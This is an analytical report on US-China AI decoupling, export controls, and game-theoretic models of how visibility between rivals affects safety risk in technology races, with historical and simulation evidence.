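# International AI collaboration, security restrictions and the risk of surprise advances between decoupled programmes

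## What decoupling, openness and a surprise leap mean in AI

The United States and China run the two leading national programmes in artificial intelligence (AI), and for a long time the two developed together. Microsoft set up Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that let engineers train much deeper neural networks. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) presents this history as a case of rivals gaining from each other's work.

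The US government has spent most of the past decade cutting such links. *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (Guancha.cn, 2026), by Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University's Center for American Studies, describes how the policy developed. The first Trump administration targeted individual firms, above all Huawei. The Biden administration restricted the inputs of AI through export controls (legal limits on selling or giving specified goods, software or knowledge to foreign parties) on advanced chips from 2022 and on high-bandwidth memory from 2024. The second Trump administration also wants third countries to build on American chips, models and standards. China has responded with limits on rare earths and a drive for self-sufficiency.

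Decoupling is the reduction of exchange between two countries' AI programmes in people, papers, models, data, chips or investment. It comes in degrees, and there has been no clean break, although the word suggests one. Two doctoral students at the University of Manchester, writing for the Internet Governance Project, divide it into less joint work, less dependence on the other country's science and suppliers, and diverging technical paths. Each of these can change without the others. They find that China still depends heavily on American technology in basic machine-learning methods, while the United States depends on Chinese manufacturing in robotics.

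Governments cut exchange to keep dangerous or strategic capabilities from a rival. Doing so may also make it harder to see what the rival is doing and to agree on safety.

### The layers of decoupling

Axios' *The stakes of a swift U.S.-China decoupling* reported in 2020 that more than 90% of Chinese students who took AI-related doctorates at American universities stayed in the United States for at least five years, according to research by Remco Zwetsloot of Georgetown University. Cai now sees uncertainty over American visas unsettling plans to stay. A Shanghai investor in Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* fears that if chips run short in China, its engineers will follow the computing power abroad.

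American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues, and in AI safety (research on keeping AI systems reliable and under human control) China overtook Britain in 2017 as the Americans' largest foreign partner. But most American safety papers have no foreign author, and the Internet Governance Project reports that fewer Chinese papers cite American research than a few years ago.

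Open weights are a less restricted link between the US and Chinese AI sectors. A developer who releases a model's trained parameters lets anyone download, run and study it, and Chinese companies typically release theirs. By late October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security had ordered federal civilian agencies to remove the products of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, from their systems. Microsoft, however, offers DeepSeek's R1 model to its cloud customers, a contrast that Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) highlights. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, cites an analyst's figure that Chinese open models have more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. He also describes China moving to keep its most capable models closed, which could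 weaken this link.

The developer of a hosted model keeps the parameters on its own servers and sells only the answers. American developers officially do not serve users in China. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Chinese engineers get access anyway through overseas proxies, and that merchants on the shopping site Taobao sell ready-made accounts for Claude, a model made by the American developer Anthropic. Chinese authorities used to tolerate this, but MacCarthy writes that they have lately told people to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing the danger of American surveillance.

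The United States is pursuing decoupling most forcefully in chips. Lin explains in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 goes beyond hardware sales to cover certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. Beijing has also contributed to decoupling. It has in effect blocked imports of Nvidia's H200, a less advanced chip that Washington had approved for sale, because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

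Very little safety information passes between the two governments. The September 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping produced an incident channel, a standing line by which one government warns another of a serious AI accident or attack, and not much else on AI, by the account in The Business Times' *The Trump-Xi truce stops at AI; who gets caught in the middle?*

Restricting one layer tends to shift activity to another. After the chip controls of 2024, Chinese companies built up sophisticated operations for training models abroad. *Anthropic propõe restrição à venda de chips à China* (2026) excerpts a July 2026 letter in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, complained that distillation (training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model) lets China get partly around the chip bans. The claim that American and Chinese AI "have decoupled" therefore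 means little unless it specifies which layer.

### What counts as a surprise leap

A surprise leap is an advance by one rival that changes its position relative to the other, and that the other, on its best prior estimate, did not expect at that time. An advance can meet either condition without meeting the other.

In an invented example, countries A and B run their best models on the same test every December. This year A scores 60 and B scores 50, a gap of 10 points. Suppose a shift of 4 points or more matters in practice. Analysts in each country write down the gap they expect next December, with a margin of error. Here are three ways the year might go.

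| Who made the forecast | Gap they expected | Gap a year later | Did the relative position change? | Did the estimate fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's analysts | 30, give or take 5 | 31 | Yes, by 21 points | No |
| A's analysts | 10, give or take 2 | 5 | Yes, by 5 points | Yes |
| A's analysts | 3, give or take 2 | 10 | No | Yes |

In the top row, A triples its lead. This puts B in serious trouble but surprises nobody, because B's analysts had watched A build enormous data centres and expected it. In the bottom row, A's analysts made a bad forecast and nothing happened. Only the middle row is a surprise leap. B is still behind, and five points does not look like much, but A may have planned to rely on a ten-point lead while it held its next model back for months of safety testing, and that plan no longer works.

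Let *g*₀ be the gap when the analysts make the forecast, *g*₁ the gap later, *f* the forecast, *r* its margin of error and *c* the smallest shift that matters. A surprise leap requires both |*g*₁ − *g*₀| ≥ *c* and |*g*₁ − *f*| > *r*.

The quantities *c* and *f* are hard to determine. The size of shift that matters, *c*, depends on what the two sides intend to do with a lead, and people will disagree about it. By definition, *f* is the best estimate that somebody actually made in advance. Headlines about a "shock" are poor evidence of *f* because they mostly reflect what newspaper readers expected.

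Usable forecasts exist. In the July letter Amodei wrote that China could not build more powerful models than the American ones without American chips. To refute this, a Chinese model built using only Chinese chips would have to overtake the American models, not just match them. In June 2026 Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Fable, then Anthropic's most advanced model, in early 2027. Tang Jie, who runs the Chinese developer Z.ai, replied that it would happen sooner. If a Chinese company matches Fable on Musk's schedule, it will attract a lot of attention, but by the definition above it will not have surprised Musk.

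Release dates also complicate the measurement of *g*. Most estimates of the capability lag (the time between one side reaching a measured level of performance and the other side reaching it) put China roughly half a year behind, usually based on when models are publicly released. But ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies seem to rush theirs out. A Chinese analyst who studies only American releases therefore has an outdated picture of American capabilities and does not know how outdated it is. Either side could be surprised by the other's advances, but Beijing may be more exposed in this respect.

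### Three routes from decoupling to a surprise

The simplest way decoupling can lead to a surprise leap is by reducing visibility, which is how accurately one side can judge the other's present capability and direction of research. Much of this visibility comes from ordinary exchange, as when co-authors talk, students go home and come back, and engineers download a rival's model and study how it works. Ending these exchanges makes estimates of the rival's progress less accurate, even if that progress doesn't change. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University makes a version of this argument in *Beyond the AI Race*, saying that the language of a race makes sharing information politically sensitive and leaves blind spots in the handling of risk.

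An analyst who knows she is missing much of the information can widen her margin of error, so that fewer outcomes count as surprises. This is honest, but it doesn't help her government much. A forecast that the gap will lie between minus 10 and plus 40 is very hard to prove wrong, but it is nearly useless for planning. The dangerous case is therefore an analyst who loses her sources but remains as confident as before.

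The second route to a surprise leap is a different research path, which a country may take because it lacks something or because it prefers to. Its rival's analysts then misjudge its progress because they are measuring the wrong thing. For example, if they forecast Chinese progress by counting chips, they will underestimate it when Chinese engineers find a method that needs far fewer chips. Global Times' *Corporate shift exposes cracks in US' China tech strategy* (2026) goes further and argues that containment created scarcity, which forced the invention of a more efficient path.

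That is a commentary in Chinese state media, and not all Chinese scholars make so strong a claim. Cai thinks pressure can have a forcing effect, but not automatically. She expects higher costs first, then a push to find substitutes, and a step change in capability, if one comes at all, only after a long time. She adds that pressure may entrench the gap if the response is duplicated effort and low-grade substitutes. ChinaTalk is more sceptical still, arguing that laboratories with more computing power can run more experiments, so there is little reason to expect those with less to find better methods faster, and that the tricks Chinese developers do find spread to American ones. An efficiency gain that both sides adopt within months barely changes the gap. It could change it more if the exchange of papers and open models had stopped, since the other side would then have to find the trick for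 itself.

A third route to a surprise is a concealed increase in scale, in which a country uses familiar methods but more chips than its rival thinks it has. There is already some evidence for this. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank cited by Hindustan Times, estimates that computing power rented abroad makes up nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips a further fifth. Anyone who counted only lawful imports and Chinese production would miss over two-fifths of the total. Decoupling makes concealment easier because open trade leaves records, which smugglers try to avoid leaving. The November rule, however, might make rented computing power easier to track, since operators who want to keep serving Chinese customers must now apply to the Commerce Department for permission, and the department learns from the applications who is renting.

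Telling these routes apart afterwards would require an estimate of what went into the model. If its developers used about as much computing power as outsiders had assumed but got far more out of it, they had found a better method. If they used much more computing power than assumed, they had hidden the scale of their work. If published papers had already described both the method and the scale, the other side was surprised because it had stopped reading them.

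A follower can close a gap quickly by distilling the leader's models or copying techniques that the leader has already shown to work. This kind of catching up happens because the two programmes are still connected, though it can be mistaken for a surprise caused by decoupling. A sudden narrowing of the gap during a period of tight restrictions is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the restrictions caused it.

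### Who wants what

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He proposes outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democracies, then an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. In the same essay, he asks Washington to withhold advanced chips from China, crack down on smuggling and unauthorised distillation, and keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible" (quoted by NDTV). These restrictions support the slowdown, because the size of the lead limits how far democracies can slow down without being overtaken. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, notes that Amodei acknowledges this constraint. Trump also wants to stay ahead, but he rejects slowing down and has been open to selling China the H200 chip.

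The argument for open exchange predates the chip controls. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the New America foundation, told Axios in 2020 that a decoupling that left the United States with no visibility into Chinese technology could be "really dangerous", and she named both AI and gene editing. She did not deny that others had exploited American openness, but asked whether the country could keep it in a more resilient form. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, had recently concluded that it could. Its report documented theft and coercion in American research but still advised against closing off whole fields of basic science.

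Sacks and Amodei disagree partly about a question of fact, which is whether restrictions weaken a rival programme more than they hide it. If they do, Amodei's policy gives more time for safety work. If the reverse is true, the United States has given up good information for a lead whose size it can no longer measure.

Bucknall and colleagues take a narrower position that amounts to partial cooperation, in which states work together or reach agreement on a few subjects while restricting each other on most others. For each area of safety research, they ask whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or create opportunities for sabotage. Work on verification (checking that a claim about a model, a training run or computing hardware is true) and on shared protocols does best by these criteria. One of the precedents they cite is from the early 1960s, when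 the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised firing of a nuclear weapon. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons. Xiao and Cai would both accept something close to this. Cai thinks the technology behind core model capability, advanced chips and military uses is unlikely to become a focus of cooperation soon. She thinks the most urgent task is to keep AI from making military miscalculation worse, and especially to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands. She also sees room for limited work on common methods of testing models and for notice of serious accidents.

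The Chinese government presents itself as the party of openness. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi urged countries to use open-source AI and said that its development "should not be a solo performance by a single country", The Daily Jagran (2026) reports. China prefers governance bodies with a wide membership. Cai wants the two countries to work through the United Nations and other multilateral bodies to involve developing countries in making AI rules. China also launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization that July, with 29 founding members according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in November that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI.

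Beijing sees American controls as containment. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay further proof that the United States is pursuing "technological hegemony", and that Chinese researchers complained that he wants cooperation and containment at once. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University said in the syndicated report that NDTV carried that if Washington wants cooperation on AI, China would like it to lift export controls and take Chinese companies off its restricted lists. The researchers' complaint has some force, since the earlier steps of Amodei's plan aim to keep China behind and the last step asks it to join the arrangement. But Beijing also restricts exchange, by turning away the H200 and moving to close its best models. Open models also help China compete, and Cai says fairly plainly that Washington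 should fear a contest over whose open models the world builds on.

### What could test these claims

Formal models of an AI race can show what follows from given assumptions, but not which assumptions fit the United States and China. For example, a model can show when it would be rational for a state to let inspectors in, or whether rivals take more or fewer risks when they know more about each other.

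Historical cases of separate programmes can show that a surprise leap happened and how. They are a poor guide to how often such leaps happen, because historians write about the surprises and seldom about the years in which a rival did roughly what everyone expected. Natural experiments, in which politics suddenly cuts one group of scientists off from another, give better evidence of cause and effect. Researchers can use them to estimate how isolation affects the amount and direction of research, though usually in fields other than AI and among scientists who weren't trying to hide their work.

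The most direct test of the definition itself is to compare dated measurements of American and Chinese models with dated forecasts, because this checks both conditions at once. It covers only the models that developers let others measure. The effects of chip and model restrictions on Chinese companies help test the claim that scarcity breeds invention, but they have to be separated from the effects of smuggling, rented computing power and distillation, which were happening at the same time. For now, the evidence on whether rivals can share safety research without giving away capability is mostly expert judgement. Past agreements can show whether safety arrangements between hostile states outlast a crisis, but only to the extent that there have been enough agreements and crises to tell.

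## Theory: how rivals race when they can and cannot see each other

A government may rush because it can't tell how far its rival has got and assumes the worst, or because it can see that the rival is close behind. Several researchers have used game theory to work out which effect is larger. Their answer depends on how hostile the rivals are, how much luck decides the race, and how much a racer gains by cutting corners.

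In all of their models, a developer can put effort into getting ahead or into making the technology safe, and effort spent on one slows the other. The winner keeps most of the gains, while a disaster hurts everyone, including the rival and countries that never joined the race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) illustrates this with the first atomic bomb. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the US government to delay so that his team could do more calculations and tests. The calculations showed that ignition was very unlikely, but some of the physicists kept worrying until after the first test in 1945. The project went ahead partly because nobody in Washington knew how far Germany had got. Newsweek quoted Albert Einstein in 1947 as saying he would have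 done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail.

### A race that the higher score always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the simplest model of such a race. Each of *n* teams has a capability *x*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *x* − *s*, builds the AI first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

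A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* = 0, but regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

The maximum *μ* determines how much ability matters relative to cutting corners. Dropping every precaution adds at most one point to a team's score. If *μ* is 10, differences in ability usually decide the race and cutting corners gains little. If *μ* is close to 0, cutting corners is almost the only way to win, and the teams take no precautions.

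Armstrong and colleagues find the Nash equilibrium under three conditions. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

With no information, teams don't know even their own capability, so they all choose the same safety level *s*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by about *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *es* to it. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely by *ε* in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that number is above 1, the teams choose complete safety.

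With private information, each team knows only its own capability. It chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again with a ceiling of 1. Strong teams expect to win, so they can be careful, while weak ones skimp on safety.

With public information, every team knows every team's capability, and only the gap *Δ* between the best two teams matters. The leader chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

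Two bitter rivals, with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, have capabilities of 1.5 (team A) and 1.2 (team B). If neither knows any capability, even its own, both choose *s* = 2/(1 × 2) = 1. A wins with a score of 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 to B's 0.2, and there is no risk of disaster. If each knows only its own capability, both divide it by 2, so A chooses 0.75 and B chooses 0.6. A wins again, but with a 25% risk of disaster. If both know both capabilities, B loses nothing by dropping all its precautions, which gives it a score of 1.2. A must keep its own score at 1.2 or slightly above to win, so its safety level can be no higher than 0.3, and the risk is 70%.

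If B's capability is only 0.3, A still chooses a safety level of 0.75 with private information and runs a 25% risk. With public information, A can see that B couldn't catch up even by dropping every precaution, so A chooses complete safety. Seeing the rival therefore raises the risk from 25% to 70% in the previous case and lowers it to zero in this one.

Comparing the three conditions fairly requires averaging the risk over all the capabilities that the two teams might have. With no information, the average risk is 1 − *μ*/2*e*, or zero if that is negative. With private information, it is (1 + *e*)²/3*μ*² when *μ* is at least 1 + *e*, and 1 − 2*μ*/3(1 + *e*) when *μ* is smaller. With public information, the paper's formula simplifies to *e*/*μ* − *e*²/3*μ*² when *μ* is at least *e*.

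| Enmity *e* | Maximum capability *μ* | Risk, no information | Risk, private information | Risk, public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The paper is known for finding that information makes the race more dangerous. This is always true when teams go from knowing nothing to knowing something, but not always when information goes from private to public. The third row shows that when enmity is moderate and cutting corners gives a large advantage, the race is safer if the teams can see each other.

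For the United States and China, only the last two columns matter, because decoupling can hide a rival's capability but a developer still knows its own. A company that measures each new model against its last one and its competitors' models knows much more about its own capability than Armstrong and colleagues assumed in 2013. They thought AI research was close to the no-information case, because people knew what resources they had but had no idea how hard AI would be.

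In the table, enmity also appears to matter more than visibility. At *μ* = 2, hiding capabilities lowers the risk by 4 or 9 points, depending on the level of enmity, while halving enmity lowers it by 14 or 19 points, depending on whether capabilities are visible. If two moderately hostile countries that could see each other's capabilities cut ties in a way that made them bitter enemies, their risk would rise from 23% to 33%, even though secrecy alone would have lowered it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest protecting private knowledge when enmity or the importance of capability is high, but add in a footnote that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

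### When luck has a say

In the 2013 model a team with the slightest edge wins for certain, and both teams know it. Real research is seldom like this. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep most of the set-up, restrict it to two states, and let the state with the lower score win sometimes. Writing *k* for a state's score, *x* − *s*, they set the chance that state 1 wins at

exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)].

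They call the number *m* the decisiveness of the race. A state that leads by 0.3 wins 57% of the time at *m* = 1, 86% at *m* = 6 and more than 99% at *m* = 20. The 2013 model is the limit as *m* goes to infinity.

A race has low decisiveness when nobody knows which approach will work, so extra effort may be wasted and an outsider may get lucky. It has high decisiveness when the remaining steps are clear and the side with more resources finishes them sooner. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the race for the atomic bomb moved from low to high decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American government greatly increased its spending. This fits the model, but the United States was also at war by then, which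 would also explain the increase.

They then consider the same three information conditions. With unknown capabilities, each state sees an even chance of being the weaker one. It can't tell whether cutting corners would help it, and it knows that its rival can't tell either, so both stay fairly careful. With private information, a state cuts safety if it knows it is weak, but not if it knows it is strong. With public information, the states respond to the gap in their capabilities. As in the 2013 paper, risk is never higher with unknown capabilities than with private information. In both of these conditions, risk always rises with decisiveness, unless the risk is zero.

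Learning a rival's capability can make a race safer or more dangerous. If two states learn that they are far apart, the laggard has little reason to gamble and the leader has little reason to hurry. If they learn that they are nearly level, a small cut in safety could decide who wins, so both cut deeply. Which effect is larger on average depends on *m*. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, public information is safer than private information when *m* is below 6 and riskier above 6.

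This is because nearly level states react strongly when luck starts to matter more. A small cut in safety no longer secures a win, so states that can see they are level stop making it. A weak state that can't see its rival never knew whether a small cut would be enough, so it reacts much less and keeps cutting safety in the hope of winning.

More visibility therefore lowers risk when luck strongly affects who wins, or when it reveals a wide gap between rivals. It raises risk when a small lead is nearly decisive and the rivals are closely matched and hostile. Visibility may not raise risk much in highly decisive races, though. At the values that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the 2013 formulas for a perfectly decisive race give a risk of 49.5% whether information is private or public. Visibility clearly raises risk in such a race only when *μ* is higher.

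In a fully visible and decisive race between bitter rivals, the leader takes complete safety precautions only if its lead is at least as large as what the laggard could gain by dropping all of its precautions. The rivals are "close" if the lead is smaller than that. Suppose Chinese AI is half a year behind, as most estimates have it. If a Chinese company could save two months by skipping all its safety work, the two countries are far apart, and showing each other where they stand should calm the race. If it could save a year, they are close. People who argue about the size of the American lead seldom say how much time safety work takes, but without that figure the models can't be used to tell whether the two countries are close.

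Emery-Xu and colleagues support this with history. In October 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. The United States built quickly in response. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only four such missiles, compared with its own 40, and by 1965 the United States had more than a thousand. Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast this with Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in full view the same month as Khrushchev's boast. The Americans could see that they were only slightly behind, and they rushed to launch their own satellite within four months.

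These cases are illustrations chosen because they fit the model, and the missile race fits only loosely. The harm from that race was a large arsenal, whereas the model is about accidents with rushed technology. The Americans had also been misled, but in the model a state can only lack information about its rival, not receive false information.

Emery-Xu and colleagues extend the model so that the loser of the race can also cause a disaster, for instance through a failed test along the way. This makes the race more dangerous, because the loser is usually the weaker state, which took fewer precautions, and because each state benefits less from its own care when its safety also depends on what the other does. This version seems more realistic for AI, since a company's system can do damage even if the company isn't in first place.

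### When a laggard gambles

In these two models, each side chooses once and the race ends, so neither can wait. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, lets the race run over many rounds. Each player has one of three levels of knowledge about the technology. In each round, it has a fixed chance of moving up a level, and it decides whether to deploy the technology or wait. If it deploys, it can use the most powerful version it knows how to build or, once it has reached the second level, a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster. At the third level, the technology is perfectly safe. A disaster lowers each player's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by *e*, which is less than 1. Each player can see how much the other knows.

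A laggard at the first level can deploy its crude version or wait, hoping to learn more before the leader finishes. It deploys when it hates losing and the crude version has a decent chance of working. If enmity is only moderate, it would rather lose than risk a disaster, and even when enmity is high, it has no reason to take the risk with a crude version that is close to useless.

Stafford and colleagues express this as enmity multiplied by the chance that deploying the crude version ends the race. In one of their examples, deploying the crude version, the most powerful one available, carries an 11% chance of disaster, and deploying a well-understood version carries 1%. If the product is 2% or less, both players can wait until the technology is safe. For example, enmity of 0.1 and a 20% chance of ending the race give exactly 2%. Somewhat above 2%, the players start to take risks once they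 are level. Above a second, higher threshold, the laggard gambles while it is still behind, and the race is then more dangerous when one player leads than when they are level.

This seems to contradict Emery-Xu and colleagues, for whom a visible tie between hostile states is the most dangerous situation. The two models differ over what catching up does for a laggard. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that catches up has gained knowledge that lets it get the same performance more safely. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a state that is closer to its rival has no safer option, only more reason to cut corners. Which model fits AI better depends on whether the knowledge that makes an AI system more capable also makes it easier to control.

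The result complicates Amodei's case for keeping China as far behind as possible. A very large lead would allow more time for safety work and discourage the laggard from gambling. But a laggard that is half a year behind, has strong models of its own and resents the restrictions holding it back seems more likely to gamble than to be discouraged. Keeping such a rival at a constant distance could be worse than either letting it catch up or leaving it far behind. Stafford and colleagues warn against drawing too much from this. They think reducing enmity, or persuading both sides not to deploy the riskiest technologies, may work better than adjusting the gap.

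Their other finding is that safety research can make a disaster more likely. In their example, enmity is 0.3, deploying the most powerful version has a 21% chance of causing a disaster, and both players hold back from using it. If researchers cut that chance to 16%, both players start to deploy it at every stage, and the overall risk of a disaster rises. Further improvements lower the overall risk, because the players are already as reckless as they can be. With higher enmity, the players are reckless to begin with, so safety improvements are more likely to help. Modest safety advances are therefore most likely to raise the risk between rivals who get on fairly well.

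### What people do when they play

Two studies put people into races of this kind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) had pairs of participants repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe development brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but it built up a risk to the player who chose it. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and the competition was otherwise the same. Early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind all contributed to unsafe choices, which participants' attitudes to risk alone could not explain.

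Armstrong and colleagues don't account for habit. The teams in their model work out the equilibrium and play it immediately. If real developers keep cutting corners because they started that way, information that arrives late may change little, even if it would have led them to cut fewer corners at the start. But the risk in this experiment fell only on the player who took it, so the experiment can't show how people behave when a disaster would also hit their opponent.

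The longest record of people playing AI races comes from Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise that began in 2018. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024, almost 200 hours in total. Four teams represent the United States, China and two technology companies. Each turn, every team commits to up to two policy actions and divides its research effort before seeing what the others have done. It may keep either the actions or the research secret. A facilitator then decides the results, often with dice. Most games had 8 to 12 players, and at least 39 of the 43 included someone working, or training to work, on AI or its governance.

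The players talked a great deal about safety, but no team ever delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of an imminent safety concern, even though the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. In the formal models, by contrast, a racer with a safe lead takes more care, and one with low enmity waits. In the games, several teams often reached the most advanced AI in the same final turn, and each then had to roll separately for safety.

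Players also did things that no racer in the models can do. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. In around a third of the more recent games, the team playing China invaded Taiwan to seize its chip factories. The facilitators report that teams stole model weights or research secrets in every game. The victims often found out only near the end that they had lost their lead. These thefts produced a kind of surprise leap, but it came from a hidden connection between the two programmes.

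Secrecy seems to have made the games less stable. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that building up military power could be less destabilising than building up cyber power, and they suggest this may be because cyber power, unlike an army, can grow in secret. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology together, at least one team usually broke the agreement secretly.

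This is weak evidence about governments. The three facilitators designed the game, ran it, judged the moves and wrote about it. They filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games and relied on memory for much of the rest. They also made technical progress faster in the game than they expected in reality, to make an impression on the players. Most players came from Europe and North America, so China's moves usually reflected a few Westerners' ideas of the country. These players portrayed China as at least as careful as the United States, whereas Emery-Xu and colleagues, in one of their extensions, assume that autocracies mind disasters less than democracies do. Neither the game nor their paper included a test of these views on Chinese officials.

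Still, the formal models leave out some of a laggard's options. In the models, a laggard can only give up or cut corners, but players in the games often used other options, such as theft and war.

### How well the assumptions fit

Most of the results above are for two racers, but the United States and China each have several leading developers, and companies in the same country also compete with each other. In the 2013 model, with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk from zero to 60% with no information and from 42% to 67% with public information. The effect can reverse with private information, because only weak teams take risks and the winner of a large field is seldom weak. At *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 4, for example, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. In the games, technology companies almost always raced each other when research was public. Hiding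 American progress from China would not address a race between two American companies.

The models also have a single finish line that settles the race for good. In practice, AI companies release a new AI model every few months, and a company that loses one round can compete in the next. If there is no final prize, *e* should be lower for any given round, and so should the temptation to gamble. But if both governments believe one of the coming rounds will settle everything, they will behave as if there were a finish line. Stafford and colleagues also consider a race that ends only when one side gives up. They expect corner-cutting to peak around when the race is about to stop being competitive, because a little extra speed makes the most difference then.

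The 2013 and 2023 models treat capability as fixed. Emery-Xu and colleagues justify this by arguing that such races are too short for states to increase their military budgets much. The assumption fits AI poorly, because rented computing power and distillation have raised Chinese capability, and export controls are meant to lower it. When a government can change its rival's capability, the same exchange that lets it learn about the rival may also help the rival catch up. A purely informational model can't separate these two effects.

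The models' most doubtful assumption is that each state knows how decisive the race is, how much its rival hates losing, and the full range of capabilities the rival might have. In reality, a government might wrongly believe that a small lead will settle everything, and cut corners needlessly. Emery-Xu and colleagues raise the further possibility that a state will cut corners merely because it thinks its rival believes this. The models also leave out analysts who lose their sources but remain just as confident in their estimates. Finally, real states decide how much to reveal. They bargain over knowledge and inspection, and they may have other reasons for openness, which Bostrom analysed in later work.

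The models address the danger of racing blind, but they do not show that decoupling produces surprise leaps. Capability is drawn at random in the same way whether or not the teams can see each other, and in *Safety Not Guaranteed* a player's chance of learning something new is the same in every round, whatever its contact with the other side. Strictly speaking, a surprise leap can't happen in the private-information race, because each team knows the full range of capability its rival might have, and a margin of error that reflected this knowledge would cover every outcome. A model in which capability is a random draw can't show whether scientists who are cut off from each other make different discoveries, or make them at a different speed, because that depends on how research works.

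## Theory: when rivals will trade knowledge or accept inspection

The racers in these models can only hurry or hold back, but governments can also bargain. The leading state might offer its rival some knowledge in exchange for restraint, or both sides might agree to limits and let inspectors check them. Both arrangements can hold between states that don't trust each other, but only under fairly narrow conditions.

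### Paying a rival in knowledge

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they aren't using it to make weapons. In a preliminary draft, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask whether an AI leader could strike a similar bargain with a laggard.

In the model, two states hold different amounts of basic AI knowledge. In each round, a state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both states. The states also split each round's earnings from what both know, while the leader keeps the earnings from what it alone knows. Any discovery might be "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race, rewards the winner and harms the loser in every later round.

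Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader discovers something, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, both race from then on. The leader is sure to reach the breakthrough first, and the laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents, because only one of them is experimenting.

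The pact needs no outside enforcer, because the laggard always stays close enough to start racing again. Cash payments often can't sustain a pact this way. If the leader paid the laggard to stay out, the gap would widen until the laggard was no longer a threat, and the leader could then stop paying. The laggard would foresee this and start racing earlier, the leader would foresee that, and the deal would unravel before it began. A single large payment fails too, because the laggard could take the money and race anyway. So the leader has to keep its rival capable, which export controls are meant to prevent.

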